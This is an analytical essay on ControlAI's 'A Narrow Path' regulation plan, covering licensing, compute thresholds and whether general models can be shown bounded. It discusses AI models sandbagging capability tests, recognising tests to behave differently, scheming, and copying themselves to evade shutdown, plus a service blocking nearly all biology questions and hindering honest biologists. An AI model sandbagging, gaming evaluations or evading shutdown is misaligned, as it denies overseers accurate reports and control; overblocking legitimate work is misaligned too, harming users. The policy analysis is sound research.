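The numbers are only illustrations, but the differences between them are enormous over the plan's 20 years. Suppose that a regulator permits 50 systems at a time, that each carries a yearly risk *p* of causing a catastrophe and that the risks are independent. Over 20 years that makes 1,000 system-years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

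1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 63%. At 1 in 100,000 it is about 1%, and at 1 in 10 million about 0.01%. "Robust" could mean any of these levels. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes, so they do not propose accepting the first figure for human extinction. The calculation shows that a regulator cannot judge a limit for one system without knowing how many systems there will be.

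Sources give different figures for nuclear power, the usual model for such limits. Wasil and colleagues report that American reactors must be designed so that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The Future of Life Institute puts the permitted risk of a meltdown at less than one in a million per year, which is 100 times stricter.

A numerical estimate of the risk can also be unreliable. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without an accident. The estimate therefore has to come from an argument, which may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake that invalidates it, and the yearly risk in that case is 1%, the possible mistake alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

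Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They report little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, whose author wanted "risk cases" instead, so that reviewers would look for ways the system could fail. They propose that an independent team write a risk case against each AI system and that the regulator weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. ControlAI's brief doesn't include such a team, and adding one might improve the brief more than adding a number would.

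ControlAI's approach does have one advantage over the tiers because it directly regulates capabilities of concern. Under the tiers, a narrow tool that excels at designing pathogens would need only an audit, like AlphaFold, because it is strong in just one of the three properties.

A regulator can manage without a numerical standard for a network that can only answer "tumour" or "no tumour", since anyone can check the argument that it is bounded. For general models, the lack of a standard leaves the outcome almost entirely to the regulator's judgment. Under the same wording, a lenient board could accept a few weeks of testing, which would make the rule a formality, and a strict one could reject every general model for 20 years.

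### Could bounded systems be useful enough?

Companies will press hard against the rule if bounded systems are much less useful than unbounded ones. Mateusz, who wrote the LessWrong essay at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that bounded systems need not be much less useful. Some combinations of abilities would let an AI system do unlimited damage that nobody could interrupt. Mateusz conjectures that other combinations would not allow such damage but would still deliver the main benefits of superintelligence, and calls these combinations the "Goldilocks Zone". Systems in the zone would be very strong at some tasks and relatively weak at others.

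One example is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them on tissue. It has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It does not need to be good at persuading people or able to copy itself to another computer, so its developer should keep those abilities out. A person or a conventional program would check each experiment before it began.

Unlike ControlAI's limit, this one confines the system's effects to a chosen field and adds constraints within that field. Mateusz also allows people to be less sure of a system's limits if they are more sure they can interrupt it in time, which ControlAI's rule does not allow. But Mateusz concedes that a very capable system might scheme in ways its overseers cannot see, so they might not know when to interrupt it.

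As evidence that an AI system can have some abilities without others, Mateusz points out that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. This evidence is weak because nobody designed that gap, and the next round of training could close it. AlphaFold, which Mateusz also cites, is better evidence because its limits follow from what its developers built it to do.

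The idea is hard to apply when the useful ability and the dangerous one are nearly the same. Mateusz would let an AI programmer write software but deny it the ability to insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. A backdoor is itself software, and a programmer good enough to find and remove one can probably write one. The developer would instead have to show that the system will not insert backdoors, or that reviewers will catch them. Mateusz accepts that fields with this overlap are common and gives medical research as another example. Mateusz also rules out fields that combine grave risks with poor understanding, including the automation of AI safety research as a whole.

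A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that bounded AI protects people only if nobody builds unbounded AI, and that a world reasonable enough to stop at bounded AI would not be rushing ahead now. Even if the leading laboratories agreed to stop, the commenter expected others to catch up and one of them to build something powerful and uncontrolled. Mateusz replied that how people weigh the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available, so a good alternative might change their minds. The objection is weaker against *A Narrow Path*, which would forbid unbounded AI by law rather than rely on persuasion. But the law would still be easier to uphold if bounded systems gave companies and governments most of what they wanted.

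## How would the licences work?

ControlAI would put a national regulator in charge of its bans and of the rule that AI systems must be bounded. The regulator would issue separate licences for training large models, running large computing facilities and building applications on a licensed model. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a simpler design, in which a developer obtains a single licence before development begins and must keep meeting its conditions through training and deployment. That would be easier for a company such as OpenAI, but it would leave out cloud providers and the customers who adapt other companies' models, and ControlAI wants to cover both.

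### The regulator

Several governments already run AI safety institutes, which study advanced models and advise on them but cannot forbid anything. ControlAI's 2025 brief would give these institutes legal powers. ControlAI's version for Britain puts the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the 2024 plan calls for regulators to be adequately independent of political decisions. The department also wants the AI industry to grow, which could make that independence harder to maintain.

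In the American version, ControlAI prefers an agency outside the Department of Commerce. Commissioners serving staggered terms would lead it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI could also accept placing the agency in the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for the regulator to work with American companies.

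A board of experts would set the thresholds for licences and could order the shutdown of a model or an application. ControlAI does not explain how this board relates to the American commissioners. The rules should establish, before any emergency, whose decision stands if the board orders a shutdown and most commissioners disagree.

ControlAI suggests that the American regulator fund itself through fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does, partly so that it makes decisions promptly. But only a few companies train the largest models, far fewer than make medicines, so a regulator that drove one of them out of the business would lose a noticeable part of its income.

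Only the international version of the brief lists penalties. A developer that breaks a ban can lose its licences, see its systems deleted and face criminal prosecution. The 2024 plan goes further and would let regulators stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently and have teams dismissed. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The brief lists no fines, which seems a mistake, since a regulator with only drastic penalties may let small violations pass.

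### What each licence requires

| | Training licence | Compute licence | Application licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developers planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Developers building on a licensed model |
| What they must provide | A plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures | Hardware tracking and checks on customers | In the American version, the purposes and sectors of use |
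| Automatic approval | None | None | Applications with no significant gain in capabilities |
| What the regulator can take away | The licence and the model, if the developer breaks a ban | The licence, if the holder is a developer who breaks a ban | The licence and the application, if the developer breaks a ban |

The British and international versions require applicants for a training licence to have plans that match the promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The American version instead requires a plan to manage the model's development and deployment "for their intended use". This wording suits a medical device better than a general chatbot, because people keep finding new uses for chatbots.

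The American version also accidentally reverses the rule on bounded systems. It would forbid AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), sent to the White House that March, sets out the same licences with the correct "can", so its text is the better one for lawmakers to borrow.

The threshold for the compute licence is low. If one chip manages 10^15 FLOP/s, about 100 chips reach it, so some universities would need a licence. A facility exactly at the limit would take

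10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years without idling, to reach the training threshold. A developer could therefore hardly train a licensable model in one unlicensed facility. But chips work faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and ControlAI does not specify which kind of number counts. The same building could be above the limit by one measure and below it by another.

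Holders of a compute licence would have to keep track of their hardware and, like banks, know their customers. This would make it harder for a developer to rent machines under a false name for an unlicensed run. The 2024 plan would also require cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's work, and would cap the computing power of each data centre. The 2025 brief contains neither measure. Under the brief, a company would lose its licence for breaking the bans on dangerous AI, but the brief sets no penalty for a cloud provider that breaks its licence conditions only by neglecting customer checks.

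The application licence is for companies that build on somebody else's model. In the British and international versions, approval is automatic if the application brings no significant gain in capabilities. For automatic approval, the American version also requires the application to be substantially similar to one that already has a licence. Applicants there must also declare each purpose and sector, and they still need any approval the sector requires. ControlAI argues that a company might otherwise build a dangerous general model, get approval for one narrow use and avoid the rules for all the others.

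### Three applicants

Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in scans, using 10^20 FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the training threshold and takes about 28 hours on one chip. The hospital doesn't need a training licence. If it rents the chip, it doesn't need a compute licence either, but the cloud provider does, and has to check the hospital's identity. The hospital also doesn't need an application licence, because its network doesn't build on a licensed model. It still has to make the short argument that its network is bounded, and satisfy the medical regulator, but it might never have to contact the AI regulator.

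If the hospital instead adapts a licensed general model to read the scans, it would need an application licence. It would declare cancer detection as the purpose and health as the sector. Approval would be automatic if other hospitals already hold such licences. The medical regulator would still have to decide whether the model reads scans well enough.

The second applicant is a company that plans a general model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion word-pieces of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes

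6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is 12 times the threshold. To finish in 100 days the company needs about 14,000 chips, 140 times the limit for a compute licence. It therefore applies for both licences before it starts, with a plan for reducing risks, a shutdown procedure and the first version of its safety case.

When the model is ready, the company wants to sell it as a chatbot. In America it must name the purposes and sectors the model will serve, which for a chatbot means nearly all of them. It could ask every sector's regulator for approval, which might take years, or it could block medical, legal and financial questions, which its customers would dislike. ControlAI meant this requirement to close a loophole, but it seems to leave the most popular AI product without a good option. A separate category for general assistants, with its own conditions, would probably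 work better than a list of sectors.

A start-up then takes the finished model and trains it further on a billion word-pieces of contracts, so that it can advise small businesses. The extra training takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, 0.03% of the threshold. The start-up needs only an application licence, which it gets automatically if better legal drafting does not count as a significant gain in capabilities. If the start-up also trains the model to operate a computer, and the model becomes much better at finding security flaws, the regulator should examine the new version properly.

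But someone has to detect the model's security skills. Relying on the start-up's own declaration would let careless applicants through, while testing every model first would mean that approval was no longer automatic. A sensible compromise would be a standard set of tests for a few grave dangers. Any applicant could run them in a day, and inspectors would repeat some of them at random.

The start-up's case also depends on how the regulator counts operations. If the original training counted towards the start-up's total, every adaptation of a licensed model would exceed 10^25 FLOP and the application licence would have no purpose. So the count has to restart with each adaptation of a licensed model. But if it also restarted for unlicensed models, a developer could get around the threshold by training with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, stopping, and training the same model with 9 × 10^24 more. ControlAI's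 briefs do not specify when the count restarts, so a law would have to do so.

### The comparison with remote workers

The 2024 plan has a second trigger, described by Miotti in the Future of Life Institute interview, which does not depend on FLOP. Testers give an AI system the same tasks as human remote workers, and if it outperforms the workers, the regulator treats it as though it had crossed a compute threshold. Remote workers are a convenient comparison because they receive instructions and deliver results through a computer, so an AI system can work under nearly the same conditions.

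The test is meant to catch capable models that are trained with less computation than the threshold. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs only a hundredth of the computation. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train would then take 10^24, a tenth of the threshold, and the developer would need no training licence. The model would be as capable as before, so it would do just as well against the workers in the test.

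Miotti chose human performance as the threshold because people can do AI research, so a system with the same general abilities could do it too, and faster. Miotti finds ordinary benchmarks less useful because they are often lists of questions that developers learn to beat, and they mostly show how one AI system compares with another. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement over an earlier model, but without human scores it doesn't show whether either model outperforms a remote worker.

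The 2025 briefs mention only "general intelligence benchmarks", without naming one. Miotti wanted governments, their AI institutes and economists to develop the measure, and expected the first attempts to be poor. They would have to choose which workers to compare systems with, since beating a typical freelancer is much easier than beating a specialist. They would also have to decide how to combine the results. A system might do better than people on 90 tasks out of 100 and fail completely at the rest. No employer could replace a worker with it, but the 90 tasks might include everything that worries the regulator. For a safety rule, averaging the results seems better than requiring success at every task, because it gives an earlier warning.

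Whether a model sets off the second trigger could depend on which workers it is compared with. Suppose a research group gives six models tasks from its own work, and none meets the standard the group expects of its employees. On a strict reading, none would set off the trigger. But the group's employees are specialists, and a regulator who compared the same models with ordinary freelancers might find that the models do better on many tasks.

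Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP need a training licence anyway, so it would hardly matter whether those models also met the second trigger. To learn whether that trigger covers any additional models, testers would have to give the same tasks to models below the threshold.

The test also comes late, because a developer who stays below the threshold needs no training licence. The regulator would learn that a model is too capable only after it exists. This is a serious gap in a plan meant to ensure that developers know a model's capabilities before they train it. Late testing is still better than none, particularly if regulators also test smaller versions and can anticipate new methods.

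### How long a fixed threshold can last

ControlAI's training threshold is the same as the one in the European Union's AI Act. It once described the most advanced models well. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, which all date from 2023 or early 2024, at about 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which anyone can download, took about four times as much to train.

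The number of models above the line is therefore well over four and growing. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, forecasts that fixed thresholds will cover 100 to 200 models by 2028, while a threshold that moved with the largest training runs would cover 14 to 16. These forecasts are rough, but a roughly tenfold difference would matter to a new agency. It could spend weeks examining each model if there were 15 a year, but with 200 it would need a much larger staff or a quicker, shallower review.

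Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting dangerous models fall below the threshold. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that nearly 600-fold drop must come from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms.

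Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability merely halves each year, which is slower than the GPT-2 figures suggest. Over the plan's 20 years it would fall by

2^20 ≈ 1 million times,

so a model that needs 10^25 FLOP at the start would need about 10^19 at the end. One chip at 10^15 FLOP/s could do that in under three hours. Progress may well slow down before then. Still, a threshold that stays at 10^25 for two decades would protect nobody against the abilities it was chosen for.

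ControlAI's board could respond by lowering the threshold. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives its agency a similar power, and would also let it raise the limit if developers offered something like provable safety guarantees. But a threshold that followed the halving down to 10^19 FLOP would cover the hospital's scan reader, which took 10^20, and the regulator would have to license much of the software industry to stop a few dangerous projects. This is a strong reason to make the comparison with remote workers the main test in later years and to treat the FLOP count as a temporary one.

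A threshold may also speed up the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres partly because companies would put their money and talent into better algorithms instead. ControlAI's training licence would have the same effect to a smaller degree, because a laboratory that needs permission for large runs but not small ones has more reason to find out how much it can do with a small one.

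A count of training FLOP leaves a different gap because it excludes computation at run time. Producing one word-piece takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 word-pieces. If it first writes 10 million word-pieces of notes, it uses about 10,000 times as much. The compute licence covers the machines that do this computation, but the 2025 briefs require their owner to track hardware and customers, not how long a model works on a problem.

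When Docker raised this in the interview, Miotti replied that it challenges but does not invalidate the use of compute thresholds. The plan's bans apply at any scale, and the comparison with remote workers measures what a system can do, however it acquired the ability. This is a fair reply about the plan as a whole, but it also means that below the threshold ControlAI relies on rules that are harder to check than a count of operations.

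Longterm Wiki also lists distillation as a way around a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up many of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. ControlAI's ban on AI systems that develop other AI systems probably addresses this, but an inspector would still have to work out where the small model's training text came from.

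Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models, which would avoid some of these problems. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a threshold. A laboratory that spends billions would stay under supervision even if each of its models took little computation, and the contract start-up would be exempt. This approach could miss a small company with a very good idea, but ControlAI's second trigger might catch it, so the two approaches would work well together.

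In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, calls its other options for slowing AI development imperfect proxies and prefers a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would check. It concedes that such a limit needs more preparation and may be hard to enforce competently. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. If the risk stayed just under 1% a month for 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 91%, so ControlAI could not accept that limit. A FLOP count is a cruder measure, but two inspectors who look at the same training run will get roughly the same number.

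### Who shuts a model down

ControlAI asks developers for shutdown procedures, which are useful only if someone starts them in time. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* doubted that companies would. Shutting down a model is expensive for the developer or cloud provider, which could lose revenue and annoy customers over a false alarm, while most of the people harmed in a real emergency would be outside the company. The commenter suggested letting the regulator shut models down and allowing companies to sue for damages if a shutdown proved needless.

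ControlAI's 2025 briefs partly address this, since the board can order a shutdown without the company's agreement. But the process takes time, because someone has to report the problem, the board has to decide, and an engineer at the company has to carry out the order. If a model is copying itself to other machines, that delay could matter more than anything else in the procedure. The commenter thought that the plan's proposal for control mechanisms built into chips might eventually let the regulator shut models down directly, with company shutdowns as a stopgap.

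Damages would also have a drawback, because a regulator who may have to pay for every false alarm will hesitate for the same reason as the company. It might be better to agree on the warning signs in advance, require the company to stop when one appears, and protect it from customers' claims when it stops. Regular drills would also help, because a company that has never switched off its main product cannot know how long that takes.

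### Vague terms and smaller applicants

In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, held one on ControlAI's plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of an entry that one participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, produced over a weekend or so. Giftson looked for weaknesses in all six of the plan's policies and reported vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, no planning for rare and extreme events, and a "lack of equity" in the licensing framework.

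The complaint about definitions is right, and the licences add more unclear terms. A start-up cannot tell from ControlAI's briefs what counts as a "significant" gain in capabilities or when its product is "substantially similar" to another. The board could clarify these terms by publishing examples, as tax authorities do.

Sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose, is a particular danger for the test that compares a model with remote workers. A developer below the compute threshold needs a training licence only if its model does well on this test, so it has a strong incentive not to bring out the model's best performance. The regulator should therefore run the test itself, or pay someone whose income does not depend on the result.

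Giftson's summary does not explain who suffers from the lack of equity, but it is probably smaller companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* observes that licensing is by nature exclusionary, citing an English law of 1552 that required licences for alehouses. If a full review cost an applicant $200,000, a company that spends billions on training would barely notice, but a start-up with five employees might give up.

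ControlAI's design protects small companies by setting the training threshold far above what most of them could afford and by giving many applications automatic approval. But the American version gives automatic approval to products that resemble existing ones, so the first start-up with a new kind of product pays for a full review, while its imitators, which may be much larger, pay nothing for one. The regulator could correct this by charging fees in proportion to revenue and making later applicants repay part of the first one's costs.

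## Can present methods show that a general-purpose model is bounded?

Miotti conceded in October 2024 that nobody had bounded a general system. Researchers have since made the clearest progress by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Developers can also test the finished model, examine its internal workings, or restrict what its users can do.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

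O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that know ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion word-pieces of text, and varied only the data. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

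The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on this test, while guessing among the four options should give 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

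The team then trained the filtered models further on 305 million word-pieces of the kind of text it had removed. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred. That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of reversing it at under $100 of computing time for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If so, the filter protects best against people who lack expertise, and much less against a state weapons programme.

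Even the unfiltered model in this study scored only just above 50% on the standard test, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how model size changes the effect of filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical word-pieces inside them. At the largest size, removing word-pieces left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents left it about as good as one trained with a 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

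Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on larger ones. But a model with 500 billion parameters is nearly 280 times the size of the largest one Rathi and Radford trained, so the extrapolation is long. It is also unclear how well the effect withstands further training in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with size in protein models.

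*DETER* (2026) adds a second step after filtering, which trains the model away from the unwanted subject. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, a model that had only been filtered caught up with the unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical text, while a model with the extra step needed 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as much text, but still only 0.010% of the amount used in the original training.

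Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks about viruses and stayed as good at the rest. But in one of the virus tasks, predicting the effects of mutations, the team could be confident of a loss for only one viral family, the retroviruses. Proving that a subject is missing from the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the related ability. Further training on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance, for at most about $80.

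Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that removes 98% of harmful documents, but only 44% of the documents it removes are harmful. In a collection with a million harmful documents, it would delete about 1.25 million harmless ones and leave 20,000 harmful ones. Developers can instead steer the dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training and then delete that part. Researchers have found that this can work even when only half of the harmful examples are labeled as harmful.

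### Supplying the knowledge again, or inferring it

A filtered model can still use information that someone shows it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstracts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, makes the same point about models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search could find the text without the model. That argument is less reassuring for a strong model, which might combine and explain papers that its user could not understand.

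A model might also work out what the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no document had named it. Such inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated material. A laboratory procedure involves many more details than a city's name, so the result does not show that a filtered model would rediscover such a procedure. But it supports the doubt about Miotti's chemistry example, where the developer also had to guarantee that the model had not inferred the missing knowledge.

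Filtering training data covers less than ControlAI's rules would prohibit. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as insulting people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds it more promising for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The breakouts and self-improvement that ControlAI wants to prohibit draw on knowledge of programming and computer networks, which a developer could hardly filter out and still sell a programming assistant.

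### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that testers put *n* requests to a model and it never gives a dangerous answer. If the true chance of a dangerous answer is *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

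After 300 trials without a dangerous answer, the testers can say that the rate of dangerous answers is probably below 1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, they need about three million trials. A computer could run one every second and finish in 35 days, but if an expert has to spend ten minutes marking each answer, the marking takes 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 working years. At a rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still give 100 dangerous answers a day.

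The formula also usually overstates the evidence. Three million rewordings of the same 100 questions are closer to 100 trials than to three million, and 100 trials give a bound no tighter than 3%. The bound also applies to each attempt, so a user's chance of success rises with repeated attempts. After 1,000 clean trials the rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate someone who makes 230 independent attempts has about an even chance of success.

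The worst problem is that the bound holds only for requests like those the testers tried. If they sample ordinary traffic, the bound covers only ordinary use. Attackers look for requests that are rare in that traffic, and no number of ordinary trials can bound how the model responds to them.

It is also hard for a developer to show that a model *cannot* do something, because poor performance may mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with only a few scraps of French. Nobody had set out to teach it French, but people could get it to produce some basic French by giving it the right text to continue.

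Evo 2, a model of DNA, is a more serious case. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 then did very badly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, and people took this as evidence that it contained little information about them. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to the released model. A linear probe is a simple formula that converts the activity inside a network into a prediction. Without any change to Evo 2's parameters, the probe predicted the effects about as well as a model that had trained on viruses. Some of that accuracy came from training the probe on 5,600 measured mutations, but Evo 2 clearly contained useful information that the original test had missed.

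Training the model on the dangerous task first, as Clymer and colleagues require, would help, but a better training method might still succeed where that one failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model can tell that it is a test, because the model might then do badly on purpose or behave better than it would with a real user. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including conversations and programming work, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored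 between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models the newest scored highest.

These scores show that the models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often a model considers the question by itself or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on this from Anthropic, which reported that its Sonnet 4.5 model mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are a minimum.

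The scores are well short of 1, so a model that hid an ability only when it noticed a test would fail to notice some tests and reveal the ability. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that the results are a random sample of the model's behaviour, and testers should not treat a clean result from an obvious test that way. They could make their tests more realistic, and Li and colleagues' method would at least let them identify the tests that are easiest to spot. Newer models are getting better at spotting tests, so testers will need to repeat this work for every generation.

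Tests of ability also become useless once models pass them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research. The company now has to write harder tasks or use less direct evidence, such as asking its staff how much the models help.

### Looking inside the model

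Interpretability could in principle get around these problems, because an inspector would not have to rely on the model's outputs. At present it works best when researchers already know what they are looking for. Li and colleagues describe several studies that used probes to find signs inside a network that the model had recognised a test. When other researchers changed the related activity, the model's behaviour on safety tests changed too. This indicates that awareness of a test can affect what a model does, rather than just correlate with it.

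But finding a subject inside a network does not show that the model can use it. Rathi and Radford's probes separated medical word-pieces from others almost as well in their filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, but the filtered models could barely answer a medical question. They had apparently learned to recognise medicine as unfamiliar. With Evo 2, the probe found more than the test of the model's outputs had. An inspector who finds nothing has learned only that one probe, trained on certain examples, failed to detect the subject in one part of the network.

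Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious method, break a network's activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can name. Rathi and Radford used one with about 16,000 features to label medical text. Another AI model described what each feature seemed to respond to, and they discarded the features with unreliable descriptions and kept 600 medical ones. The labels were good enough to train a useful filter, but they contained errors, and Rathi and Radford note that such features are worse than simple probes at classifying text. To prove that a model lacks an ability, an inspector would need a complete and reliable inventory of its features and would have to know how they combine. Sparse autoencoders are far from meeting that standard, since they still mislabel some medical sentences.

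O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have done little work on how a network that never learned something differs from one that learned it and then had it suppressed. They published their models partly so that others could study this difference. For ControlAI's rule, this may be the most useful question in interpretability, because the answer would let an inspector distinguish a model that cannot help with a task from one that can but refuses.

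### Restricting access and monitoring

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide who uses it, block whole subjects and watch for misuse. Anthropic, for instance, launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, which hindered honest biologists. Such measures can greatly reduce the danger even if nobody knows exactly what the model can do. But they are part of the service rather than the model, and they have to be working all the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months the company's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations. A safety case that relies on such filters therefore needs evidence that they work and that they are switched on everywhere.

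### Safety cases and risk reports so far

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model could do such harm only if it were as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and also had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Tests cited in support indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

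*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit and its tests as thoughtful. They also found that it never defines severe harm, does not make clear which parts of Google it covers, and has no argument about what would make it expire. The last gap matters because the case relies on the absence of abilities, such as situational awareness, that are useful in a product and that Google is working to add.

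The reviewers mainly dispute the first step, because people have done great damage without stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike crash is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight always stops people who lack exceptional stealth.

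Google DeepMind presents its case as an argument from inability, but this objection shows that it depends on Google's staff catching a model that is not an expert at stealth. If nobody were watching, even a clumsy model could do harm. The case therefore needs evidence about Google's oversight, and the reviewers found only an analogy with human employees.

Anthropic instead publishes risk reports that describe threats and judge how likely they are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) deals with the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

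METR (2026) was much more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the months since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such work.

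That outcome is awkward for a rule that requires the developer to prove its case in advance. The conclusion was probably right, but some of the evidence for it came from deploying the model. Under *A Narrow Path*, a regulator with only Anthropic's original report should have refused permission.

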